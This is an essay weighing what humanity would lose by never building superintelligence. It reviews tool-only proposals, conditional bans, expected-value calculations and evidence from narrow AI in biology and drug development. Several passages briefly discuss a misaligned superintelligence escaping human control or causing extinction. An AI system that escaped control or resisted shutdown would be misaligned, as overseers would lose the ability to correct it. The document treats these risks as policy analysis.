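# What Would Be Lost by Never Building Superintelligence

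## What it would mean never to build superintelligence

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, set out from the start to build machines that match people across the whole range of mental work. Many researchers expect such machines to lead to superintelligence. Others fear that people would lose control of superintelligent systems and might not survive. Some of them want governments to stop development short of superintelligence, so that humanity relies on controllable tools instead.

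If that arrangement were permanent, it would have an opportunity cost, which is economists' term for the value of the best alternative that a choice gives up. Here the alternative is whatever a superintelligence would have brought. On the hopeful view, that includes cures for ageing and disease, great wealth and the settlement of space, but only if the superintelligence were aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the values of the people it serves. The opportunity cost also depends on how much of the same good people could achieve with weaker machines.

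Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the step below superintelligence. It is a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks and can work autonomously, though definitions vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as human-level performance in all cognitive domains. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, sets a higher standard. In Keep The Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he reserves "full" AGI for systems that equal top experts at essentially everything, which no single human does. He asks the reader to imagine the ten most competent people they know combined into one tireless worker who speaks 100 languages and costs less than the minimum wage. At a minimum, superintelligence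 would be many such workers running at 100 times human speed and coordinating closely.

Tool AI is AI that people keep under their control by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability. A tool-only settlement is a lasting arrangement that allows tool AI and forbids autonomous AGI and superintelligence. People would still have a great deal of AI under such a settlement, so the dispute over what they would lose is largely about how good the tools could become.

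### Where Aguirre draws the line

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a test for distinguishing tools from more dangerous systems. He reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his view, a system is dangerous when it has all three to a high degree. Aguirre argues that this combination is what makes humans effective, and that a machine with it could replace people wholesale.

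Aguirre sets out the rule in *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. He worries least about systems with only one of the properties. An auction bot bids without supervision but does nothing else; a small language model can talk about almost anything, though not very well; AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is brilliant at a single game. A system with two of the properties is more useful and riskier, and he would permit it under careful management. One example is a passive "oracle" that knows a great deal and reasons well but only answers questions. He would prohibit any system that combines all three.

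The three properties come in degrees, so the rule is less precise than a count of how many a system has. Aguirre would also allow general systems at a human level but not a superhuman one, and he treats his categories as points on a continuous spectrum. Someone would have to decide how much autonomy is too much for a system of a given breadth and skill.

Aguirre also wants people to keep control of AI tools by staying closely involved in what they do and not handing them key decisions. Where a tool does act alone, he says its makers should guarantee limits on its actions, which means giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a human can always shut the program down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs.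 Aguirre acknowledges that extending this method to large AI systems is very ambitious, so part of his plan depends on research that may not succeed.

For enforcement, he relies mainly on controlling computing power. Governments would track the computation used to train and run AI and put hard caps on both. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. Makers of more limited systems would be protected from strict liability. The most capable systems would need safety guarantees before anyone developed or released them.

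Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" under these rules. Present systems are already powerful, he says, and users have explored only a small part of what they can do. Many of the programs that outperform humans, in scientific prediction or image recognition for example, are narrow ones that his rules allow. Nuclear physics already has physicists, and medicine has biologists and chemists, who could work much faster with better tools and without a machine that takes over their jobs.

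He concedes that cures for all diseases, and the end of ageing if it is possible, would take longer, and he calls this "a real cost". But he argues that medical advances would be of little use to a civilisation wrecked by AI-driven instability. He gives no figure for the delay, though the size of the loss depends on it. If a cure took thirty years with good tools instead of ten with a superintelligence, people would die of the disease for another twenty years, and if human researchers with tools never found the cure, those deaths would continue indefinitely.

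Aguirre also argues that if AGI offers some enormous benefit that tools cannot provide, people can wait until they know how to build it safely, and almost everyone will still share in the reward. This argument works only if the wait eventually ends, so it does not support a permanent ban. The claim that we would lose little by never building superintelligence therefore depends entirely on what tools can provide.

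### A picture of the tool-only world

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit focused on emerging technology, published a scenario of what life with such tools might look like. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it for the AI Pathways project after interviews and several rounds of comment. Thirteen people contributed to the tool AI scenario, including Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek and researchers from Google, DeepMind and Anthropic. A companion scenario describes "d/acc", a future of decentralised and defensive technology. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* places both scenarios in the years up to 2035 and presents them as starting points for criticism, without predicting or endorsing either.

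In the tool AI scenario, developers scale up powerful systems with limited agency, which assist people rather than act for them. These systems deliver many of the benefits that others expect only from AGI. Research speeds up, and researchers keep their jobs. The economy still changes a good deal. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends that give citizens a share of production that does not depend on wages. Poverty remains a problem. Aguirre similarly forecasts that without AGI, AI would replace far fewer whole jobs but would probably still displace very many workers over a period of years.

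Erkers has acknowledged that the tool path also has costs. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) covers the trade-off between safety and speed, along with the case for human oversight and democratic control.

The scenario is weak evidence about the size of the loss. It describes a future meant to be plausible under stated conditions, and a plausible story cannot establish how many discoveries tools would yield. It also covers only a decade. That is long enough to show tools at work in hospitals and laboratories, but most of what critics fear losing, such as the end of ageing or settlements beyond Earth, would probably come well after 2035 on a tool-only path.

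Nearly every expert interviewed preferred a future of this kind, "at least for the near term", according to a passage that a reader quoted under the institute's announcement. The result surprised the reader, who had run a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, where a ban on AI agents drew one vote out of 39. The poll option had implied a permanent ban. A member of the project replied that the interviewees had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution, and that they might have reacted quite differently to a future "locked in forever".

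### "Never" and "not yet"

A temporary ban on superintelligence and a permanent one can look identical for decades, since both forbid companies to build it now. They differ in what people lose. Under a temporary ban, people who die during the delay lose their chance of a cure, and everyone else receives the benefits late. If the ban never ends, every future generation loses everything that only a superintelligence could have supplied. The losses from delay may be large, but they are limited, and estimates of them do not measure the losses from a permanent ban.

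Most of the prominent proposals amount to "not yet". On 22 October 2025, a group including Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon called for a prohibition on superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Their statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeats these conditions almost word for word. Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* announced the declaration on 4 March 2026 on behalf of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive organisations. Aguirre likewise allows that humanity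 may one day choose to build stronger and "more sovereign" systems, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban with no end date, yet they too expect humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding would cause human extinction. This leaves open a different outcome once techniques and understanding have changed. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, have drafted a treaty with a similar aim. It would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as it takes to solve the critical problems of alignment, potentially decades. The researchers list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the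 treaty's drawbacks but accept it because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

A conditional ban can become permanent if scientists never reach consensus, or if they do but the public keeps refusing. Signing the October 2025 statement doesn't commit anyone to never building superintelligence, but signatories who think its conditions may be impossible to meet have reason to ask what would be lost if it were never built.

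Fewer people defend "never". Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should relinquish technologies too dangerous to develop, including intelligent robots. The protest group Stop AI has campaigned for a permanent ban. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence. If he is right, waiting to build one until it can be controlled would mean never building it.

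H.F., a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, made an unusually explicit case for accepting the human condition as it was before anyone took smarter-than-human AI seriously. In the world H.F. described, humans remain the dominant intelligence on Earth for more than 10,000 years. Narrow AI advances little beyond its level when H.F. wrote, people live little longer than modern medicine allows, and everyone dies within about a century of birth. H.F. argued that the surest way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it. H.F. also reported that most effective altruists found such a future undesirable and that even Yudkowsky would not say AGI should never come.

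H.F. withdrew the proposal in January 2024 because H.F. had come to think that permanently stalling technology was unrealistic. The retraction left open whether such a world would be good. H.F.'s world would also have much less technology than a tool-only settlement, which would let narrow AI improve and let doctors use it against ageing. Treating everything missing from H.F.'s world as a result of forgoing superintelligence would therefore overstate the loss.

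Critics of a permanent ban argue that even the milder settlement would give up too much: cures that would save billions of lives, more wealth than human labour can produce, a civilisation spread beyond one planet, and perhaps a better understanding of how to live. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Ageing and disease will eventually kill everyone now alive unless someone finds a remedy.

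### Systems already in use

In his March 2025 essay, Aguirre could describe tool AI as roughly what already existed, since general systems needed constant human oversight and autonomous ones were limited in scope. That description has dated quickly. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) recounts how, in the last days of 2025, technology commentators on X declared that AGI had arrived. They were responding to a series of updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which could now complete complex tasks far more reliably and with far less supervision. They were excited about the prospect of a general system that could do almost any work people do on a computer.

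General agents were in wide use by late 2026, and they have all three of Aguirre's properties to a considerable degree. A strict tool-only rule would therefore apply to products that people already rely on. Their makers would have to restore human approval at important steps, narrow the range of tasks or withdraw the product. Aguirre thought society could probably manage tool AI systems "at least as long as they stay comparable" in power to the leading systems of his day, but the leading systems have since become more powerful.

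The effect on existing uses of AI would depend on what the law restricts. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues mainly restricts training, the costly process that produces a model. It would forbid new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations (a million billion billion) and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and that limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could keep using current AI for safe purposes, but no developer could lawfully train another model on that scale. A rule against autonomy could instead allow a large question-answering model but shut down a smaller agent that acts without asking. The treaty would mostly prevent future improvements, whereas a limit on autonomy would also take away some of the help that people have now.

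## How to calculate what is lost

The loss from a tool-only settlement depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody knows. Superintelligence might go well or end in disaster. Economists approach such choices by giving each possible outcome a value and a probability, then comparing the probability-weighted average for each choice. No one can put trustworthy numbers on the future of humanity, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter most and which ones lead people to disagree about the loss.

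### The formula

Let S be the value of a future in which superintelligence goes well, F the value of a future in which it fails, and T the value of the tool-only world. Let p be the chance that superintelligence would go well. The gross loss from never building it is S − T, which is what people would miss if success were certain. The net loss allows for failure:

net loss = pS + (1 − p)F − T

The first two terms give the expected value of building superintelligence, meaning the average of the good and bad outcomes weighted by their chances. When the net loss is negative, people are better off with tools. Setting it to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

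p = (T − F) / (S − F)

Forgoing superintelligence is the better choice when the chance of success is below this figure.

In this example, human extinction is worth 0, the good outcome 100, and the tool-only world 20. Failure means extinction, so F is 0. The gross loss is then 80, and the break-even probability is 20 percent. If the chance of success is 50 percent, building superintelligence is worth 50 on average, and the net loss from forgoing it is 30. If the chance is only 10 percent, building is worth 10, and people gain 10 by keeping to tools. The table shows the results for better tools or a worse failure. All the values are illustrative.

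| T | F | Gross loss | Break-even chance of success | Net loss if p is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 percent | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 percent | −10 |
| 20 | −100 | 80 | 60 percent | −20 |
| 60 | −100 | 40 | 80 percent | −60 |

Raising T from 20 to 60, to represent better tools, halves the gross loss but triples the break-even probability. A negative F represents an outcome worse than extinction, such as suffering on a vast scale that nobody can end. With T still at 20, an F of −100 also triples the break-even probability but leaves the gross loss unchanged.

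F could also be above zero. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone. If failure were worth 10 on average and the tool-only world 20, the break-even probability would fall to about 11 percent. If failure were worth more than the tool-only world, building would be better whatever the odds.

The most common mistake is to quote the gross loss as the whole answer. A list of the cures and riches that superintelligence might bring describes S, and treating it as the total loss means assuming that p is 1. The opposite mistake is to assume that disaster is certain without defending that estimate. This sets p to zero, which removes S from the formula, so even a very large benefit would not change the result.

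The values measure how good each outcome is, which may not rise in proportion to years of life or income. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. If a life twice as long were exactly twice as good, they would have no reason to refuse. Someone who refuses values the years they already expect at more than half of the doubled lifespan, which raises T relative to S. Bostrom's simplest model does count years directly, with 1,400 for success, 40 without superintelligence and none for failure, so in that model building superintelligence is worth the risk if the chance of success is above about 3 percent.

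### Choosing the baseline

T is more fairly set to the value of a world in which tools keep improving than to the value of the present world. Using the present world is simplest, but it overstates the loss by including things that people with tools would achieve even under the ban. How far tools could raise T depends mostly on what they can do for medicine and incomes.

Bostrom gets his figure of 40 years by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and rounding the result. The calculation assumes no medical progress. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which he relaxes later in the paper. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years without AGI, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

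Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of patients. He thinks a sudden change around the arrival of AGI would more likely be for the worse, for instance through new bioweapons, drone swarms or a major war. His reasoning covers a fairly short period, though. A permanent settlement would allow centuries for clinical trials, so present death rates are a poor guide to T in the long run.

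T must also include the chance that the tool-only world goes wrong. Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette, where a player can stay safe by declining to play. He prefers the example of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will die without it, and the sensible decision depends on both risks.

In *Pause For Thought* (2023), his review of a debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. Without AI, he saw a more than 50 percent chance that within 100 years people would "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela", citing engineered diseases, stagnation, rising authoritarianism and falling birth rates. Both figures are personal guesses, and they cover different outcomes, because the second includes economic collapse, which a country can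 survive. Alexander thought a short, well-planned pause might improve the odds considerably, so he did not conclude that AI developers should hurry.

If a tool-only world is worth 60 when it goes well and 10 when it decays, and each is equally likely, then T is 35. The break-even probability falls from 60 to 35 percent, so leaving out the decay makes the ban look better than it is.

A third baseline is superintelligence built later and more safely. In the first example, with T at 20, suppose that building now has a 50 percent chance of success and that decades of research raise the chance to 80 percent. The delay subtracts 5, because some benefits arrive late or never reach people who die in the meantime, so building later is worth 75. A permanent ban then loses 30 compared with building now and 55 compared with building later. The better the prospects for safe superintelligence in the future,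 the more a permanent ban gives up, even if building it today would be reckless.

### Enhanced humans and emulated brains

People might also become more intelligent themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares favour this route in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their book. They think aligning a superintelligence is possible, but that present researchers are too easily fooled by their own ideas to do it. People somewhat more intelligent than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own errors reliably enough to solve the problem. Such people would be far easier to trust than an equally capable AI, because they would share the brain architecture and emotions of everyone else.

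*HIA and X-risk part 1*, a blog post by tsvibt (2025), argues that smarter people would make human extinction less likely. It uses the reversal test, which comes from an earlier paper by Bostrom. Few would say that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so an increase would probably help. A critic could reject the first step, since a less intelligent species might never have built nuclear weapons or dangerous AI. The test also doesn't show how large the benefit would be or when it would come.

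Yudkowsky and Soares have heard from biotechnology researchers about promising approaches to enhancement, but they think it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. It would require many enhanced researchers, who would need years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that such a group might seize power. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they say that augmented people could never compete with a superintelligence. Enhancement would therefore recover only part of S directly, and would matter more as a way to build superintelligence safely later.

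Brain emulation would copy the workings of a human brain into a computer. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, considers it as a way to make AGI that understands the human world. Scientists understand human thought poorly, and without a full theory of the brain, the surest method would be to build a close replica, which is far beyond present engineering. Even a successful emulation would have only human intelligence, so its makers would still have to find a way to surpass it.

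Emulation also faces a legal obstacle. A rule like Aguirre's, against systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, could well forbid it, because a working emulation could act on its own, take on any kind of task and perform as well as the person it copied. People who count on emulation to reduce the loss need an agreement that exempts it.

We can include another route by giving it a probability and a value. If T is 20 without enhancement, a 25 percent chance that enhancement produces a world worth 80 raises the tool-only world's overall value to 35. The probability should also account for politics. Alexander called genetic enhancement "even more bannable" than AI. A society determined enough to forbid superintelligence permanently might forbid genetic enhancement for similar reasons.

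### The chance that the ban lapses

A ban meant to be permanent can still fail. Alexander found it hard to imagine a total stop on AI lasting more than a few years, though he allowed that it might delay AI by a few decades. Countries outside the agreement could continue their work, and training methods and chips would improve until someone could train a dangerous system on ordinary machines. When he tried extreme limits on computing power in an online forecasting tool, the latest date he could get for transformative AI was 2070, against a default of 2040. Those dates come from 2023, and the tool's assumptions are open to dispute, but a permanent ban would have to survive every later improvement in computing.

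Let c be the chance that the ban lapses and someone builds superintelligence, and let q be the chance that it then goes well. The ban is worth T if it holds and qS + (1 − q)F if it lapses. Weighting these by their chances and solving as before gives a new break-even probability:

p = (1 − c) × (T − F)/(S − F) + cq

This is a weighted average of the old break-even probability and q, the chance of success after a lapse. With S at 100, F at 0 and T at 20, the old break-even probability was 20 percent. Suppose the ban has an even chance of lapsing. If governments lift it in an orderly way after safety research has raised q to 80 percent, the break-even probability rises to 50 percent, which makes a ban much more attractive. If a secret project breaks the ban and q is only 10 percent, the break-even probability falls to 15 percent.

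Whether a ban that might fail is worse than one that holds depends on how it would end. Bostrom lists several ways it could end badly. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or covert programmes, or hardware could keep improving during the ban, so that AI leaps ahead when the restrictions end. He also warns that an effective worldwide prohibition is more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. By contrast, a pause by one leading company ends on its own when a competitor catches up.

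### Now, later or never

Many arguments for speed compare building superintelligence soon with never having it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" "a false dichotomy". They say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they think the alternative to rushing is taking the time to do the work properly.

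They also answer the objection that people who are now ill would die because of delay. They argue that delay would not deprive these patients of a cure, because a superintelligence built in haste would kill them along with everyone else, and that they would have better odds with ordinary biomedical research, assisted by narrow AI. For patients whom medicine cannot save in time, they recommend brain preservation, in the hope that later doctors could revive them. No one has yet revived a preserved person, so brain preservation adds an unknown amount to T.

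Their reply depends on p, the chance that building now succeeds, being very low. If p is 1 percent and T is 20, a ban is clearly better, but someone who puts p at 70 percent will see the same delay as a sacrifice of real lives. The reply also doesn't support a permanent ban. If careful work could raise the chance of success to 50 percent, never using that work would lose 30, not counting the losses from the delay.

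Bostrom agrees that timing matters. He compares launching immediately with never launching only as a first step, and the rest of his paper asks how long people now alive should want to wait. Most of the waits he calculates are short, often a few years or less. Long waits make sense in his models when the initial danger is very high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. Faster progress shortens the wait, and waiting achieves little if there is almost no progress. Never launching is best only in the extreme case where the initial danger is enormous and research hardly reduces it.

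A simple example shows why people should eventually stop waiting to build superintelligence. Suppose each year carries a 1 percent chance of some unrelated catastrophe that ends everything. At first, another year of research raises the chance of a good superintelligence from 50 to 52 percent, or 51.5 percent after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, so waiting is worthwhile. Later, another year of research raises the chance only from 80 to 80.5 percent. The risk of catastrophe brings that down to 79.7 percent, which is lower than if they hadn't waited, so by then they should build.

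Aguirre's case for waiting, in Keep The Future Human, is that people who wait can still build superintelligence later, but people who rush and fail may get no second attempt. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open so that people can decide after learning more.

Suppose T is 60 and the chance of success looks like 50 percent today. Further research will show, with equal likelihood, that the true figure is 90 percent or 10 percent. Building now is worth 50 and never building is worth 60, so a person who considers only those two options would choose never to build. But people who wait for the research can build if the figure is 90 percent, for an expected 90, and keep their tools, worth 60, if it is 10 percent. Waiting is therefore worth 75, the average of the two. A permanent ban loses the extra 15 because it forbids people to build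 even if the research is favorable.

Aguirre's argument therefore supports delaying superintelligence but not forgoing it forever. His claim that "almost everyone" would still enjoy the rewards also weakens as the wait grows. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over ten years. If the wait lasted a century, almost everyone alive at its start would die before seeing the benefit.

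Even a sincere delay could become endless. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. A society could do the same without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors will then have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would usually break this pattern, though a single dominant power or an international body might keep postponing. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on one of his interviews, reports that he thinks it unlikely but possible that humanity will overshoot and never build AGI.

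The risk of endless delay reduces the value of waiting. In the research example with T at 20, building now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 55. A one-in-five chance that the wait never ends cuts the value of waiting to 48, which makes building now the better choice. With T at 60, the same risk cuts the value of waiting only from 75 to 72, and waiting remains the best choice. A person who expects much from tools therefore has more reason to wait despite this risk.

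### Superintelligence or only AGI?

S may also be too high because some of the benefits would come without superintelligence. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that human-level AGI could do dangerous jobs and drudgery, and perhaps replace workers at low cost. It accepts that these benefits might justify some risk, but finds the case for going beyond human-level AGI much weaker, because enthusiasts seldom explain how greater intelligence would end poverty or climate change. These problems persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. A solution would also need to be morally acceptable, affordable and quick, and there may be no such solution.

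The objection about coordination is strong, since a better plan does not make anyone follow it. But the chapter mainly argues against taking large risks now in the hope that superintelligence will arrive in time to fix the climate. Much of its doubt is about the foreseeable future, and the research it cites on AI's weaknesses dates from 2024 or earlier. A permanent ban would also rule out a superintelligence built centuries from now, and arguments about near-term usefulness do little to lower the estimate of that loss.

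The chapter draws attention to an outcome that the simple formula omits, in which superintelligence does no great harm but disappoints. If a safe superintelligence is equally likely to deliver the full 100 or only 30, S is 65. With T at 20 and F at 0, the break-even probability then rises from 20 to about 31 percent.

The calculation can include AGI as a level, G, between T and S. If tools bring 20, AGI 70 and superintelligence 100, then a tool-only settlement loses 80, of which 50 comes from the ban on AGI. A law that allowed AGI and banned only superintelligence would lose 30. Such a law might be hard to maintain, because AGI could help build its own successors, and many AGIs working together at high speed would already meet some definitions of superintelligence.

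It also matters whether superintelligence would make a benefit possible or only bring it sooner. Replacing human labour probably needs only AGI. Many cures may need neither, if human scientists with good tools would find them eventually. The permanent loss is whatever human researchers could never achieve, however long they worked. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that some scientific problems may be too hard for even the best human scientists, and nobody can list them in advance. The record of narrow AI tools gives some indication of how far people can get without superintelligence.

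## What narrow AI tools have delivered in science and medicine

The best-documented narrow tool is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. It does nothing else, so even a strict rule permitting only narrow tools would allow it.

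### Protein structures

Finding one protein's structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) counts about 130,000 unique structures solved this way since the 1970s, while databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, released AlphaFold 2's predicted structures for over 200 million proteins for free. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) estimates that 218,000 articles have used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods.

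Hill and Stein found that biologists added experimental structures to the public archive at almost the same rate in the years after AlphaFold's release as before it. One reason is that AlphaFold's predictions are not always accurate. In a comparison of about 100 proteins that they cite, roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. The program also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a particular molecule attached. Hill and Stein add that tenured specialists may prefer the work they trained for.

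AlphaFold's predictions did make it easier to determine protein structures by experiment. In the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out the structure from the resulting pattern, which is much quicker if they can start from a similar structure. Unusual proteins had no such template. By the end of the period Hill and Stein studied, researchers who solved proteins without a close relative in the archive used an AlphaFold prediction as their template more than half the time.

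Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found a larger effect on the people who adopted the tool. Researchers building on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures than a baseline of structural biologists, though they published only 2.5 percent more papers. The total number of structures could still have been flat if other researchers submitted fewer, or if the most active laboratories were the most likely to adopt the tool. The study compared researchers with similar earlier careers, which reduces the second problem but does not remove it. Google DeepMind supported the work, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods and the report.

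Hill and Stein also compared later research on proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021, where a prediction added little, with research on proteins whose first structure came from AlphaFold. If the predictions were useful, research on the second group should have grown faster, and it did. Across some 547,000 proteins, the number of papers on the second group rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the first, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Papers on the second group were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes an unrelated cause for the growth less likely.

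The same comparison showed no increase in early drug research, where chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is imprecise and the data cover only about three years. Hill and Stein suggest that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to start a drug programme. Researchers first have to show what the protein does and that it matters in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Biologists are now doing more of that work on the newly predicted proteins, so drug research on them may increase later.

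In 2024, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which extends the method to predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs.

### Genomes and antibiotics

Genome models make predictions from DNA sequences, roughly as AlphaFold does from protein sequences. DeepMind's AlphaGenome (2025) takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how the sequence affects gene activity. Researchers can change one letter and see how the prediction changes, which helps them find the mutations that cause a disease.

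Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, can also write DNA. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics, but these experiments were confined to the laboratory and have not benefited any patients.

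Stokes and colleagues at MIT, in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), tested whether 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing and trained a model on the results. They then used the model to rank about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. One of the high-ranking compounds, which the team named halicin, was first studied as a possible diabetes treatment. It cured mice of an infection that resisted standard antibiotics. In 2025 another MIT team used AI to design new molecules, two of which worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and MRSA. These are real discoveries, but many drugs that cure mice fail in people.

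### Drugs designed with AI

Developers can use AI to choose the protein that a drug should act on, to design the molecule, or both. Rentosertib, meant for a severe lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was the first reported drug for which AI did both. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2025), Ren, Aliper and colleagues describe how software from their company, Insilico Medicine, picked the enzyme TNIK as a target and generated a molecule to block it. It took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety studies. Singh puts the usual time at three to four years in *AI in drug discovery* (2026).

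AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports the first test in patients, a small 12-week trial of 71 people, of whom 17 took a placebo and 54 took one of three doses. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. Those on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, gained 98.4 ml on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 ml.

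With only 18 patients on each dose, these averages are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of 119 ml, plus or minus 130 ml, so chance could account for it. Seven patients in the 60 mg group had serious adverse events, compared with three on the placebo. The data on quality of life were inconclusive.

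A larger trial will give a better answer. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a placebo-controlled study of 320 patients over 52 weeks. The company announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). AI seems to have saved about two years at the start of a drug development process that can last 15 years.

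Evidence on AI-discovered drugs as a group is still thin. Phase 1 trials check whether a drug is safe, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials confirm this in more patients. In a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, cited by ProMarket, 80 to 90 percent passed phase 1, compared with a historical norm of about half. Only about 40 percent passed phase 2, which was the industry's usual rate. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer, more favourable comparison, also based on limited data, with phase 2 success rates of 45 percent for biotechnology companies built around AI and 29 percent for the whole industry.

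The AI figures for phase 2 are similar, at 40 and 45 percent. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the choice of industry average, which is 40 percent in one comparison and 29 percent in the other. The table starts from a third set of averages, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In this set, about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent pass phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent pass phase 3. The other two rows are illustrative and assume that AI does not change the phase 3 pass rate.

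| Assumption | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Drugs that pass all three, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 70 percent | 33 percent | 27.5 percent | 6 |
| AI improves phase 1 only | 85 percent | 33 percent | 27.5 percent | 8 |
| AI improves phases 1 and 2 | 85 percent | 45 percent | 27.5 percent | 11 |

Even in the best case, nearly nine in ten drugs would fail. But about two-thirds more drugs would succeed from the same number entering phase 1, which would be a large gain for patients. Improving only the phase 1 success rate would help much less, because most drugs that pass phase 1 fail later.

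No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA expects to decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is open to dispute, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Other candidates have failed, including a treatment for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics that did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

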